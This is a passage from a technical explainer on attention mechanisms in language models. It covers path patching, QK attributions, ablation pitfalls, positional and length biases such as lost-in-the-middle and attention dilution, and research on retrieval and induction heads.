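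Path patching is more precise because it changes what one component receives from another without changing the first component's other effects. If one head copies "sixty" to the full stop and a second head reads it there, patching only the connection between them should change the answer. If the first head also sends the number directly to the output, patching that path should have a separate effect. Of these tests, path patching most directly tests a claim about a route through the model, but someone has to propose the route first.

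### Why a head attends where it does

The tests so far can establish that attention to a clause matters, but not why a head attends to it. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions for this purpose in July 2025. They first use sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network, to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of features. An attention score before the softmax then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side:

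$$\text{score}_{ij}=\sum_f\sum_g a_{f,i}\,a_{g,j}\left(u_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,u_g\right)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_{f,i}$ is how active feature $f$ is at position $i$, and $u_f$ is its direction. Suppose a "looking for a deadline" feature has activity 2 at the question, and a "number of days" feature has activity 3 at the clause. If the expression in brackets is 0.5, this pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contributions gives a list of possible reasons for the attention.

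To decide which heads to explain, the researchers calculate how much information each head carries between features that matter for the answer. This avoids explaining high attention weights that have no effect. They then test the explanation by strengthening or weakening a feature in the queries or keys of selected heads. Because this leaves the heads' value vectors unchanged, it directly tests why the heads attend where they do.

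Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature in the Aunt Sally case was a test of this kind. The researchers also traced how "Sally" got this feature. At "Sally", first-name queries in earlier heads matched keys for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." A single attention score can also have several causes. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the query at the second "Mary" matched both the word that had followed the first "Mary" and names of aunts and uncles in general.

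In the multiple-choice case, the model was asked when the Second World War ended and given the options 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). The heads that carried "B" to the answer had queries related to giving a multiple-choice answer and keys marked "correct answer". They also generally tended to attend to correct answers, even without the multiple-choice signal. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it at A or C, the model's choice changed. But they could not fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the earlier steps.

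The method also gave an unexpected result when researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had guessed that the model would first work out a banana's colour and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

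The main limit is still the competition between positions, where the researchers must find the important inhibitory effects by hand. A clause with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.73 if the only competing position has a score of 2, but 0.27 if that position has a score of 4, even though the clause's own feature pairs are the same in both cases. An account of this competition is the most important thing still needed to explain why a model did *not* attend to a clause.

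The problem remained in May 2026. Luger and colleagues note that a head could attend to one kind of word when it is present, and otherwise to another, by giving the first kind higher scores. They had studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they could not detect such rules. Rotary position encoding further complicates the problem because it makes scores depend on the distance between positions as well as on the features in the residual stream.

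*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) breaks up the scores another way, by comparing how queries and keys vary together when they share a chosen feature and when they don't, with everything else held constant. The difference isolates the directions in which the head matches that feature. The method recovered the right directions in a simplified task with known features, and the paper also applies it to large language models.

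### Where these tests go wrong

Other heads may compensate for a removed one. In GPT-2 Small, when researchers removed a head that copies the right name to the output, a backup head partly replaced it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a removed component's effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1.0 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3, and a researcher could easily dismiss the head as unimportant.

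Kamath and colleagues probably encountered this in the Aunt Sally case. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the answer, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They attribute the difference to later heads, which otherwise start attending to the name themselves. Freezing gives a better estimate of what the chosen heads normally contribute, while a test without freezing measures what happens if those heads fail and the rest of the model can still adapt. A paper should specify which of these it measured.

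Interventions such as zero ablation, random noise and very strong changes to a feature can also put the model into a state that never occurs naturally, so a wrong answer may not reveal anything about its usual behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, therefore warns users to treat zero ablation with caution. Patching in values from a real prompt is safer, but those values may not fit the rest of the text. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new kinds of prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

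Controls matter as much for heads as for words. Suppose that removing ten "notice-period heads" lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, but removing ten random heads from the same layers lowers it to 62%. The first drop is then little evidence that the chosen heads are special. The random heads should also be about as active as the chosen ones. Otherwise, most of them may do nothing on this text, and almost any active heads would seem special by comparison.

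Researchers should also choose heads using one set of questions and test them on another, preferably with different wording. Even if none of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B had anything to do with the task, about 51 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Testing those heads again on the same questions would make them look important for the same accidental reason.

Finally, the code may be wrong. In the first version of Rana's paper, the patching program reused stored values that earlier patches had changed. The corrected version checks that the model's output stays exactly the same when a patch changes nothing.

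### A checklist for attention-based claims

- Which model, heads and layers do the weights come from, and are they averages?
- How often does the same pattern occur when the model answers correctly?
- Did the researchers change the text or the model's internal values, and did the answer change?
- Did equally large changes to random words or comparable heads have less effect?
- Did they choose the heads on one set of examples and test them on another?
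- Does the result hold with a different way of removing or replacing the same thing?
- If the claim is that low attention *caused* an error, did more attention to the same passage correct it?

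## Why do position and length affect whether a fact is used?

Researchers have proposed several causes for the U-shaped accuracy curve that Liu and colleagues found in 2023, including the transformer's causal mask, position encoding and residual stream. Training may also reward a model for using some parts of a text more than others. Length is a separate problem, because in a longer text each head divides its attention among more tokens, wherever the needed fact appears.

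### How the causal mask favours the start

Take a text of three tokens, and suppose that every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, the last position contains a third of each token. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the positions now hold mixtures. Position 1 holds only token 1, position 2 holds half of token 1 and half of token 2, and position 3 holds a third of each token. The shares at the last position become

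$$\text{token 1: }\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{11}{18},\qquad \text{token 2: }\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{5}{18},\qquad \text{token 3: }\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{2}{18}.$$

Token 1 now accounts for more than half of what reaches the last position, although no head gives it more weight than the other tokens. It can reach that position by three routes, token 2 by two, and token 3 by only one. Each additional layer adds routes for the early tokens, and after ten layers token 1's share would be 99.8%.

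Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that something similar happens when attention depends on content. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the share of token $j$ in position $i$ after $t$ layers. For a network that consists only of causal attention layers, there are constants $C$ and $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}P^{(t)}_{i1}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t\ \text{ for } j>1.$$

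With enough layers, every position contains almost only information from the first token. The bound on how much other tokens contribute shrinks faster for later tokens. The proof assumes that the query, key and value matrices stay within bounds. It also relies on the softmax giving every permitted token a weight above zero, so every permitted path between tokens keeps some weight. Letting each position attend only to a window of recent tokens slows this collapse but doesn't prevent it.

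The theorem could explain an advantage for the start of a text, but it leaves no room for one at the end.

### Position encodings and distance

A position encoding that favours nearby tokens pulls in the other direction. In ALiBi, an encoding used by the open models BLOOM and MPT, the attention score drops by a fixed amount $m$ for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues derived how this combines with the causal mask. Up to constant factors, a token $x$ positions back has a share of

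$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

after $t$ layers. The binomial term counts the routes, which multiply with distance, while the exponential term is the decay. Their product peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. In a model with 32 layers, that is about 49 tokens for $m=0.5$ and 304 tokens for $m=0.1$. So in a long text, the mask and the decay by themselves would favour a region some way back from the end, which is a hump and not a U.

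RoPE has a much weaker effect in this analysis. Wu and colleagues studied a head that uses only the slowest of RoPE's rotations, with a query and key pointing in nearly the same direction. The decay then depends on the square of the angle between them. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the angle is about 0.1 radians and its square is about 0.01, so the attention weight hardly changes. Barbero and colleagues showed that queries and keys pointing in other directions need not produce any decay.

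### Adding the residual stream

Wu and colleagues left open why real models do not collapse onto their first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the missing factor is the residual stream. In each layer of their model, attention supplies a share $\lambda$ of a position's new content, and the remaining $1-\lambda$ is carried over from that position's previous content. The table shows each token's share at the last position when this model is applied to the three-token example.

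| Layers | Share from attention in each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no residual stream) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1 (no residual stream) | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

With moderate mixing, the middle token contributes the least. Token 1 contributes through many routes and the residual stream preserves token 3's content, but token 2 benefits only a little from either. A residual stream doesn't guarantee this result, because when half the content comes from attention, ten layers bring back most of the collapse onto token 1.

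Herasimchyk and colleagues proved more generally that, in an infinitely deep network, the collapse depends on the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers. Later tokens keep some of their share unless the sum is infinite, in which case the first token ends up with all of it. Real models have a few dozen layers, so the theorem doesn't determine what happens in them, but it identifies this sum, the total mixing, as the quantity to measure.

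This theory's influence profiles came much closer to the measured ones than plain rollout did. For the ALiBi models, the researchers left the text's content out of the calculation and used only the mask, the position encoding and the measured mixing. They also tested the theory by strengthening or weakening the attention layers' contribution in six models. The theory correctly predicted whether influence would shift towards or away from the start and the end in all 24 comparisons. However, they measured each position's average effect on the next token, and they leave to later work whether this explains the lower accuracy for facts in the middle.

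### A U-shape before training

If the bias comes from the design, an untrained model should already have it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, tested this. Random weights produce attention scores close to zero, so each position attends almost equally to all the tokens before it, as in the three-token example. For a long text and $H$ attention layers without a residual stream, Chowdhury derived the influence of a token at relative position $x$, where $x$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

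$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, a token's influence relative to the average is $\ln(1/x)$, where $x$ is its position as a fraction of the text's length. A token 1% of the way into the text has 4.6 times the average influence, one in the middle has 0.69 times the average, and the last one has almost none. Adding the residual stream creates a spike in influence at the last token.

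Measurements agreed closely with the formula. Chowdhury gave the 24-layer architecture of Qwen2-0.5B random weights and measured how strongly each of 2,048 positions affected the final one. The curve was U-shaped, and it was almost the same with RoPE removed (a rank correlation of 0.99). Rotating a random vector produces another random vector, so RoPE cannot favour any distance before training. Trained queries and keys aren't random, so RoPE may matter after training.

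The trained Qwen2-0.5B also had a U-shaped curve when averaged over 200 texts. The most influential positions had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times as much afterwards. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't remove the dip in the middle. One reason may be that a model learns from error signals that travel back along the same routes, so the signals that could teach it to use the middle are also weak.

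The spike at the end does not fully explain the advantage that Liu and colleagues found for the last passage, which was about a hundred tokens long. Before training, the spike covers only the last token, which in a typical test belongs to the question. In the trained model, the raised influence extended over the final 10% to 15% of the text, so this wider rise, which is what matters for documents, developed during training.

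Chowdhury also calls Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument partly circular because they took their mixing values from trained models. The objection is fair if the question is where the bias comes from. It is a weaker criticism of their predictions, because they calculated the mixing without using the influence curves they were trying to predict.

### What training rewards

Another possible explanation is the tasks a model is trained on. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, borrowed two tests from research on human memory. In free recall, the model receives a list of 64 nouns and must repeat all of them in any order. In running span, it must repeat only the last one to seven. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on these tasks from random weights, so the models had never seen ordinary text.

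Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything and tended to begin with the start of the list. Those trained on running span did best on the most recent words. Training the GPT-2 models on both tasks together made their recall of the whole list U-shaped. Llama's recall stayed nearly perfect throughout, but its answers now began from both ends of the list. Filling in a missing part of a sequence, a task closer to ordinary language modelling, gave similar results, with a much shallower dip in Llama.

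On this account, the models learn to favor the end because doing so helps them. The preference for the start needs another explanation, since free recall rewards every position equally. The researchers suspected that left-to-right processing causes it. A recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time, also preferred the start, whereas T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. The recurrent network's result doesn't fit the explanation based on routes through causal attention, so the order of reading may matter in more than one way.

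Attention sinks also seem to be involved. Disrupting the attention layers with strong sinks made the GPT-2 models lose their U-shaped recall curve and recall less of the whole list, but barely affected their performance on the running span task. However, entire layers were disrupted, and these do more than maintain a sink, so the effect may not come from the sinks.

The experiment shows that a mixture of demands can produce the curve, but not whether the same mixture shapes models trained on ordinary text. *CoMemo* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from InternVL2, a model that processes images and text. In 1,000 samples, both the training signal and the trained model's attention were concentrated on nearby tokens and the first token. This fits an account based on training demands, but also Chowdhury's account, in which the model's design weakens the signal from the middle.

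Wu and colleagues had already found that training data affect which positions a model favours. Their small attention networks received eight labelled items and had to label a ninth that matched one of them. When the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions during training, deeper networks favoured earlier items, but there was no U-shape. The U-shape appeared when the match was always either first or last in training and the network had a position encoding. MIT News reported that Wu advised fine-tuning a model if its data are known to be biased, as well as adjusting its design.

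### Built in or learned?

Chowdhury measured the influence of each position, averaged over many texts, while Salvatore and colleagues measured how many words a model recalled, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. A position can have little influence on average and still matter a great deal when it holds the answer. If a question closely matches one clause in the middle of a contract, a trained attention head may find that clause even though the clauses around it have almost no effect. Accuracy therefore doesn't have to follow a U-shaped curve even when average influence does.

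Comparing different designs trained on the same text helps separate the effects of design from those of data. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) makes this comparison between Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, and two models of similar size from the Mamba family, which have no attention and carry information forward in a recurrent state. Each model answered 800 questions, each with ten documents, one of which contained the answer.

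| Model | Accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle | Accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | +5.2 points | +7.5 points |
| Mamba-2.8B | −0.1 points | +7.7 points |
| Mamba2-2.7B | −1.8 points | +10.5 points |

Only the transformer did better when the fact was at the start, as expected if causal attention produces that advantage. All three models did better when it was at the end, so neither attention nor RoPE can be necessary for that. Common features of their training text might explain the advantage at the end, but in the recurrent models, the recurrent state itself may produce it. The models also differ in ways other than their use of attention. In a closer comparison between two 8-billion-parameter models, adding a few attention layers to Mamba2 raised the advantage at the start by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

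The prompt mattered at least as much as the model's design. Putting the question both before and after the documents gave a Mamba model a 10.3-point advantage for facts at the start, where it previously had none. A different template reduced the transformer's advantage there from 7.0 points to 0.5. Behera and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory, and held back 1,855 questions for a later test.

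Training can also flatten the curve without changing the model's design. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) presents a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The method removed the dip in Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and raised accuracy in the middle by up to 18 points. In all 12 comparisons across six models, it improved accuracy both on average and at the worst position, and three curves became statistically indistinguishable from flat. Training used contexts of 20 documents, but the improvement carried over to contexts of 30.

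This is strong evidence against the view that the architecture fixes the accuracy curve. It is compatible with a built-in tendency that training may strengthen or overcome, which Chowdhury explicitly allows for. The fading of the effect in recent models also suggests that the architecture does not fix the curve, since many of them still have a causal mask and a residual stream. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the twenty-document test with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, the last being about ten questions out of 500.

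Training demands can explain this change more easily than design can, because developers can change a model's training without changing its design. If newer models were trained to find facts throughout long texts, their curves should be flatter. But Li and colleagues compared finished models that differ in size, data and training, so their results cannot identify the cause. Llama's nearly flat curve suggests that size may sometimes be enough to flatten the curve.

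The bias persists in some settings. Li and colleagues measured a gap of 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on school mathematics and science questions surrounded by other text. Accuracy sometimes fell sharply when the question moved from the end to the middle, and the drop grew as the context got longer. These tasks require reasoning, and a model that can look up a fact in the middle may still struggle to solve a problem stated there.

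### Why longer texts dilute attention

A fact can also lose attention without moving, simply because the text around it grows. Suppose that one relevant token has an attention score $\Delta$ higher than each of the other $N-1$ tokens, which all score the same. The softmax gives it a weight of

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}.$$

If the relevant token's attention score is $\Delta = 5$ higher than that of every other token, and the others score equally, it gets $e^{\Delta} \approx 148$ times the weight of each. That is about 60% of the total attention in a context of 100 tokens, but only about 1.5% in a context of 10,000.

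| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

For a fact to keep the same attention weight, its score's lead over the other tokens' scores must grow by about 2.3 whenever the text becomes ten times longer, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of the length. Training only on short texts does not require a model to learn such large leads.

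Real texts make this harder because their irrelevant tokens have different scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a longer text is more likely to contain a token that scores highly by coincidence. If the irrelevant scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens falls to about 0.48. Near misses are a bigger problem. If the key token in a clause about a sixty-day *payment* period has a lead of 4, it takes as much weight as 55 ordinary tokens, which may partly explain why a single near miss lowered accuracy in Chroma's tests.

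The logarithmic rule follows from the softmax, and other functions avoid it. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If $k$ tokens score high enough above the rest, each keeps a weight of $1/k$ however long the text becomes. This result assumes the scores are given, and a model with α-entmax would still have to give the right tokens the high scores.

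This applies to the attention weights of a single head, and a token with a small weight can still contribute usefully. Determining whether dilution causes wrong answers therefore requires measurement.

### Dilution in working models

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 to read a collection of documents and give the code number of the one that answers a question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. The model processed each document separately and used the same position numbers for every document, so the position of the right document cannot explain the results.

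The table shows results for questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The second column gives the size of the right document's contribution to the output of layer 19, relative to the whole output. The last column gives results for a conventional search model, which compares the question with each document separately and so has no softmax over the collection.

| Documents | Right document's contribution | Some head in layer 19 ranks it first | Language model answers correctly | Search model answers correctly |
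|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The layer's output shrank by only about 36% between the smallest and the largest collection, but its content changed almost completely. With 500 documents, the output came mostly from the right document, and with 10,000 it was a mixture of wrong ones. At 5,000 documents, at least one attention head still gave the right document the highest score for a third of the questions, but the model answered fewer than a fifth of them correctly.

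Dilution is only part of the explanation. With 10,000 documents, the heads in this layer rarely ranked the right document first, so the matching also got worse. The search model's accuracy fell a long way too, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. The paper also reports that Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same task, but this is weak evidence of dilution because the search model's decline was almost as large.

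Stronger evidence comes from changing the softmax. One method, SSMax, multiplies every score by $s\log N$, where $s$ is a number the model learns. A lead of $\Delta$ then gives a weight of roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+N^{\,1-s\Delta}},$$

which no longer shrinks with length if $s\Delta$ is greater than 1. For $s=0.43$, the value at the start of training, a lead of about 2.3 is enough. With 10,000 documents, SSMax raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. Letting the later layers attend only to the 256 most promising documents raised it to about 19%. An artificial sink, which allows a head to leave some of its attention unused, reached only 2.5%, as it doesn't improve the right document's standing against the wrong ones.

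The two successful interventions both reduce competition from irrelevant text, which supports the diagnosis, but they do not remove the problem. SSMax raised the right document's share of attention in layer 19 from 0.18% to only 1.9%. Gollapudi and colleagues found the same dilution in a second small model, but they tested the remedies in a model built for one task, which became worse at other tasks.

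Using the same scaling for every head may not be ideal. A head that looks for a single token needs sharper attention in a long text, but one that averages over many tokens may not. *AdaRoPE* (2026) therefore argues that each head should have its own adjustment.

Some papers use "dilution" in a broader sense. In *FocuSFT* (2026), the term includes attention lost to sinks and to favoured positions, and this loss can be large even in a short text. On one sample of 4,096 tokens, a model with standard fine-tuning gave 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, and the paper's training method raised this to 41.4%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a kind of dilution that doesn't depend on length. As each layer adds to the residual stream, an early layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of what later layers receive,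 and scaling the attention scores would not directly correct that.

How much the scaling helps also depends on the task. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that, at 16,000 tokens, the scaling raised a model's score from 99% to 100% for finding one planted fact and from 92% to 98% for finding the right one among several similar facts. The score for following a chain of variable assignments through the text rose only from 17% to 19%, so most of those failures probably have another cause.

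## Which attention heads fetch information from the context?

Position and length affect how much attention a passage gets. This matters most in the heads that carry facts from the context to the answer, so researchers have tried to identify these heads and test what a model can still do without them.

The best-understood kind is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a contract names "Harwick Ltd" on page 1 and "Harwick" appears again on page 9, an induction head at the second "Harwick" attends to "Ltd" and raises its logit. It can find "Ltd" because a head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one. The position of "Ltd" therefore records that the previous token was "Harwick", and the query at the second "Harwick" can match that. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*,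 found that removing induction heads from small models made earlier text much less useful for predicting later tokens. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed induction heads from models with up to 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models then predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

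### The retrieval score

Induction heads rely on repeated wording, but a question about a contract may share few words with the clause that answers it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that can still fetch the answer, and named them retrieval heads. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, they counted a head as copying a generated token if the head's highest attention weight fell on the same token in the planted sentence. This gives the head a score for each test:

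$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\text{tokens of the planted sentence that the head copies}}{\text{all tokens of the planted sentence}}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence at ten depths. They called heads with an average above 0.1 retrieval heads. In the models they tested, from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only about 3% to 6% of heads exceeded this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model had largely the same retrieval heads as the original.

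The researchers then switched off the highest-scoring heads. Every model scored below 50 out of 100 on finding the planted sentence after losing 50 of these heads, about 5% of all its heads. Removing 50 random heads did much less harm. The damage grew as more retrieval heads were removed. For example, one planted sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. When some retrieval heads were gone, the model's answer mentioned the sandwich but not the park. When all of them were gone, it named the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Mistral 7B also got worse at answering questions about recent news articles, and its F1 score fell by up to 23.1%.

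### The same test in newer models

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a passphrase of five random characters in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Switching off OLMo-2-7B's 87 retrieval heads reduced its accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while switching off 87 random other heads changed nothing. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.58, so the model could still retrieve more than half of the passphrases without them. Switching off random heads again made no difference. Some of the contrast between the models comes from the scoring, which counts a passphrase with one wrong character as a complete failure.

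Bayram also tested what these heads need in order to find a distant passphrase. Barbero and colleagues had found that Gemma 7B relies mostly on the slow rotations of RoPE. When Bayram set the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 entries to zero in OLMo-2's top 30 retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 0.18, compared with 0.98 when 32 random entries were set to zero. The slow rotations seem to matter for retrieval itself, at least in this task.

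Which heads count as retrieval heads depends on the detection method. Bayram compared a quick method, which checks how often a head's highest weight falls on the passphrase just before the answer, with a stricter measure of copying. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads identified by either method were identified by both. In Mistral-7B, the choice of method changed the conclusion. Disabling the slow rotations in half of the heads identified by the quick method lowered accuracy by about 0.2, but doing the same to control heads lowered it by about 0.4. When the stricter measure was used to select the heads, accuracy fell to zero, and disabling the slow rotations in control heads had no effect. These last figures come from a single run.

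Searching by ablation instead of attention doesn't produce a unique list of heads either. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five Qwen and Gemma models a record with a website's name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. One search removed heads one at a time, and another removed a growing group. The resulting lists had only three to five heads in common, but removing the heads on either list did about equal damage. This would be expected if several heads can do the same job, and it means that a paper can identify a set of important heads without finding all of them.

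Kadir and colleagues also found that a head's activity may reflect the question more than the retrieval. They trained a classifier to tell from the activity of 20 heads whether a model was retrieving a network address, and it was almost perfect on held-out examples. But when the context contained no record, it still gave a positive result for every question about an address. Filtering out unspecific heads solved this in the Qwen models, but not in the Gemma models.

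The active heads also change from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. Switching off whichever heads were copying at each step hurt performance far more than switching off an equal number of the heads with the best average scores. This comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers let the model generate each token, picked the heads that had attended to that same token in the context, and then made the model try again without them. Other heads, including several with high average scores, partly took over, but they couldn't keep the whole answer correct.

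### Longer texts and pictures

If the answer is in a picture, there is no word to copy, so the original score doesn't apply. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how much attention the question's tokens give to the relevant text or picture. This follows *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which scored heads by attention from the question to the context. Some passages attract attention whatever the question, so Li and colleagues measured again with the question replaced by "N/A" and subtracted the result.

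In six models that process both text and images, the 5% of heads with the highest scores changed with the length of the input. On average, 71% of the heads found for text at 128,000 tokens were also found at 8,000 tokens, and for images the overlap was 60%. When the researchers removed the top 58 heads found at 8,000 tokens from Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more fell to 9.1% for text and zero for images. When they instead removed the top 58 found at 128,000 tokens, accuracy on inputs of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens fell to zero for both.

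This is encouraging for anyone who has to look for heads in short texts because long ones need too much memory. But most of the heads were on both lists, and these shared heads may have caused all the damage, so the experiment doesn't show that heads found at only one length matter at the other.

Switching the heads off only while the model wrote its answer did much less damage than also switching them off while it processed the input. So some of the retrieval happens before the model starts to answer, probably at the tokens of the question. An attention map that shows only where the answer tokens attend would miss this earlier retrieval.

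Li and colleagues also tested models on questions about long documents, which require more than finding one item. The percentages are for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Test | All heads | Without retrieval heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2 | 5.7 | 32.2 |
| SlideVQA | 71.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 |

Removing random heads lowered scores by 16 to 19 points here, so part of the drop from removing retrieval heads probably reflects general damage. The difference between the two drops is still large, at 26.5 points on the first test and 43.7 on the second.

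### Attending to a fact and passing it on

Suppose the contract gives the notice period as "sixty" days and the model answers "60". The tokens differ, so no head gets any credit for copying under the score from 2024, even if one of them supplied the number. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) scored heads by what they contribute to the answer instead. For each position $j$, they calculated

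$$\phi_j=\alpha_j\,\big(u\cdot W_O v_j\big),$$

where $u$ is the direction that raises the logit of the right answer. This is the "push towards sixty" in the earlier invented example. A head's score is the total push from the relevant passage minus the average push from an equally long stretch of other text. In the paper's illustration, one head gives the words "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing towards the answer "Yuki", while another gives them only 0.08 and adds 1.3 to the logit.

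Gema and colleagues tested this on NoLiMa, the benchmark in which question and answer passage share few words. They measured ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the wording of an answer with the correct one. With all its heads, Qwen3-8B reached 0.401. Removing the 50 heads that ranked highest by their new score reduced this to 0.000, while removing the 50 that ranked highest for copying reduced it only to 0.292. Without the 50 heads found by the new method, the model remained good at arithmetic and at recalling facts from training, so it doesn't need those heads for everything.

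The method picks heads that push towards the right answer, which might be enough to explain why removing them hurts performance. To check this, Gema and colleagues removed heads that pushed just as strongly towards the answer, but mainly from text outside the relevant passage. Removing these heads made almost no difference.

The new score's advantage over attention weights is less clear. When the researchers scored heads by attention but kept the comparison with other text, removing 50 heads of Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, ROUGE-L fell to 0.118 after removing the top 20 heads by attention, but only to 0.369 after removing the top 20 by the new score. Much of the improvement over the copying score may therefore come from comparing the passage with the text around it. Like direct logit attribution, the new score misses a head's indirect effects.

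Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, made a similar distinction for images. They tested four models, each with 4 or 8 billion parameters, by giving them several pictures and a question about one of them. A "pointer" head gives the picture in question more attention than the other pictures. A "writer" head produces an output from which a small trained classifier, or probe, can identify that picture. Each model has 1,152 heads, and the top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers had only 35 to 47 heads in common.

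Park and colleagues then removed up to 30 heads at a time while the models answered questions such as whether the picture with a sofa also contains a bottle. Removing heads that were both pointers and writers lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only writers lowered it little more than removing random heads, which fits the general warning that a probe can read information in a head's output that the model doesn't use. Removing heads that were only pointers had a modest effect on average. In InternVL3.5-8B, though, removing enough of them did at least as much harm as removing the heads that were both, so the conclusion that retrieval heads must both point and write doesn't hold in every model.

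### Retrieval during written reasoning

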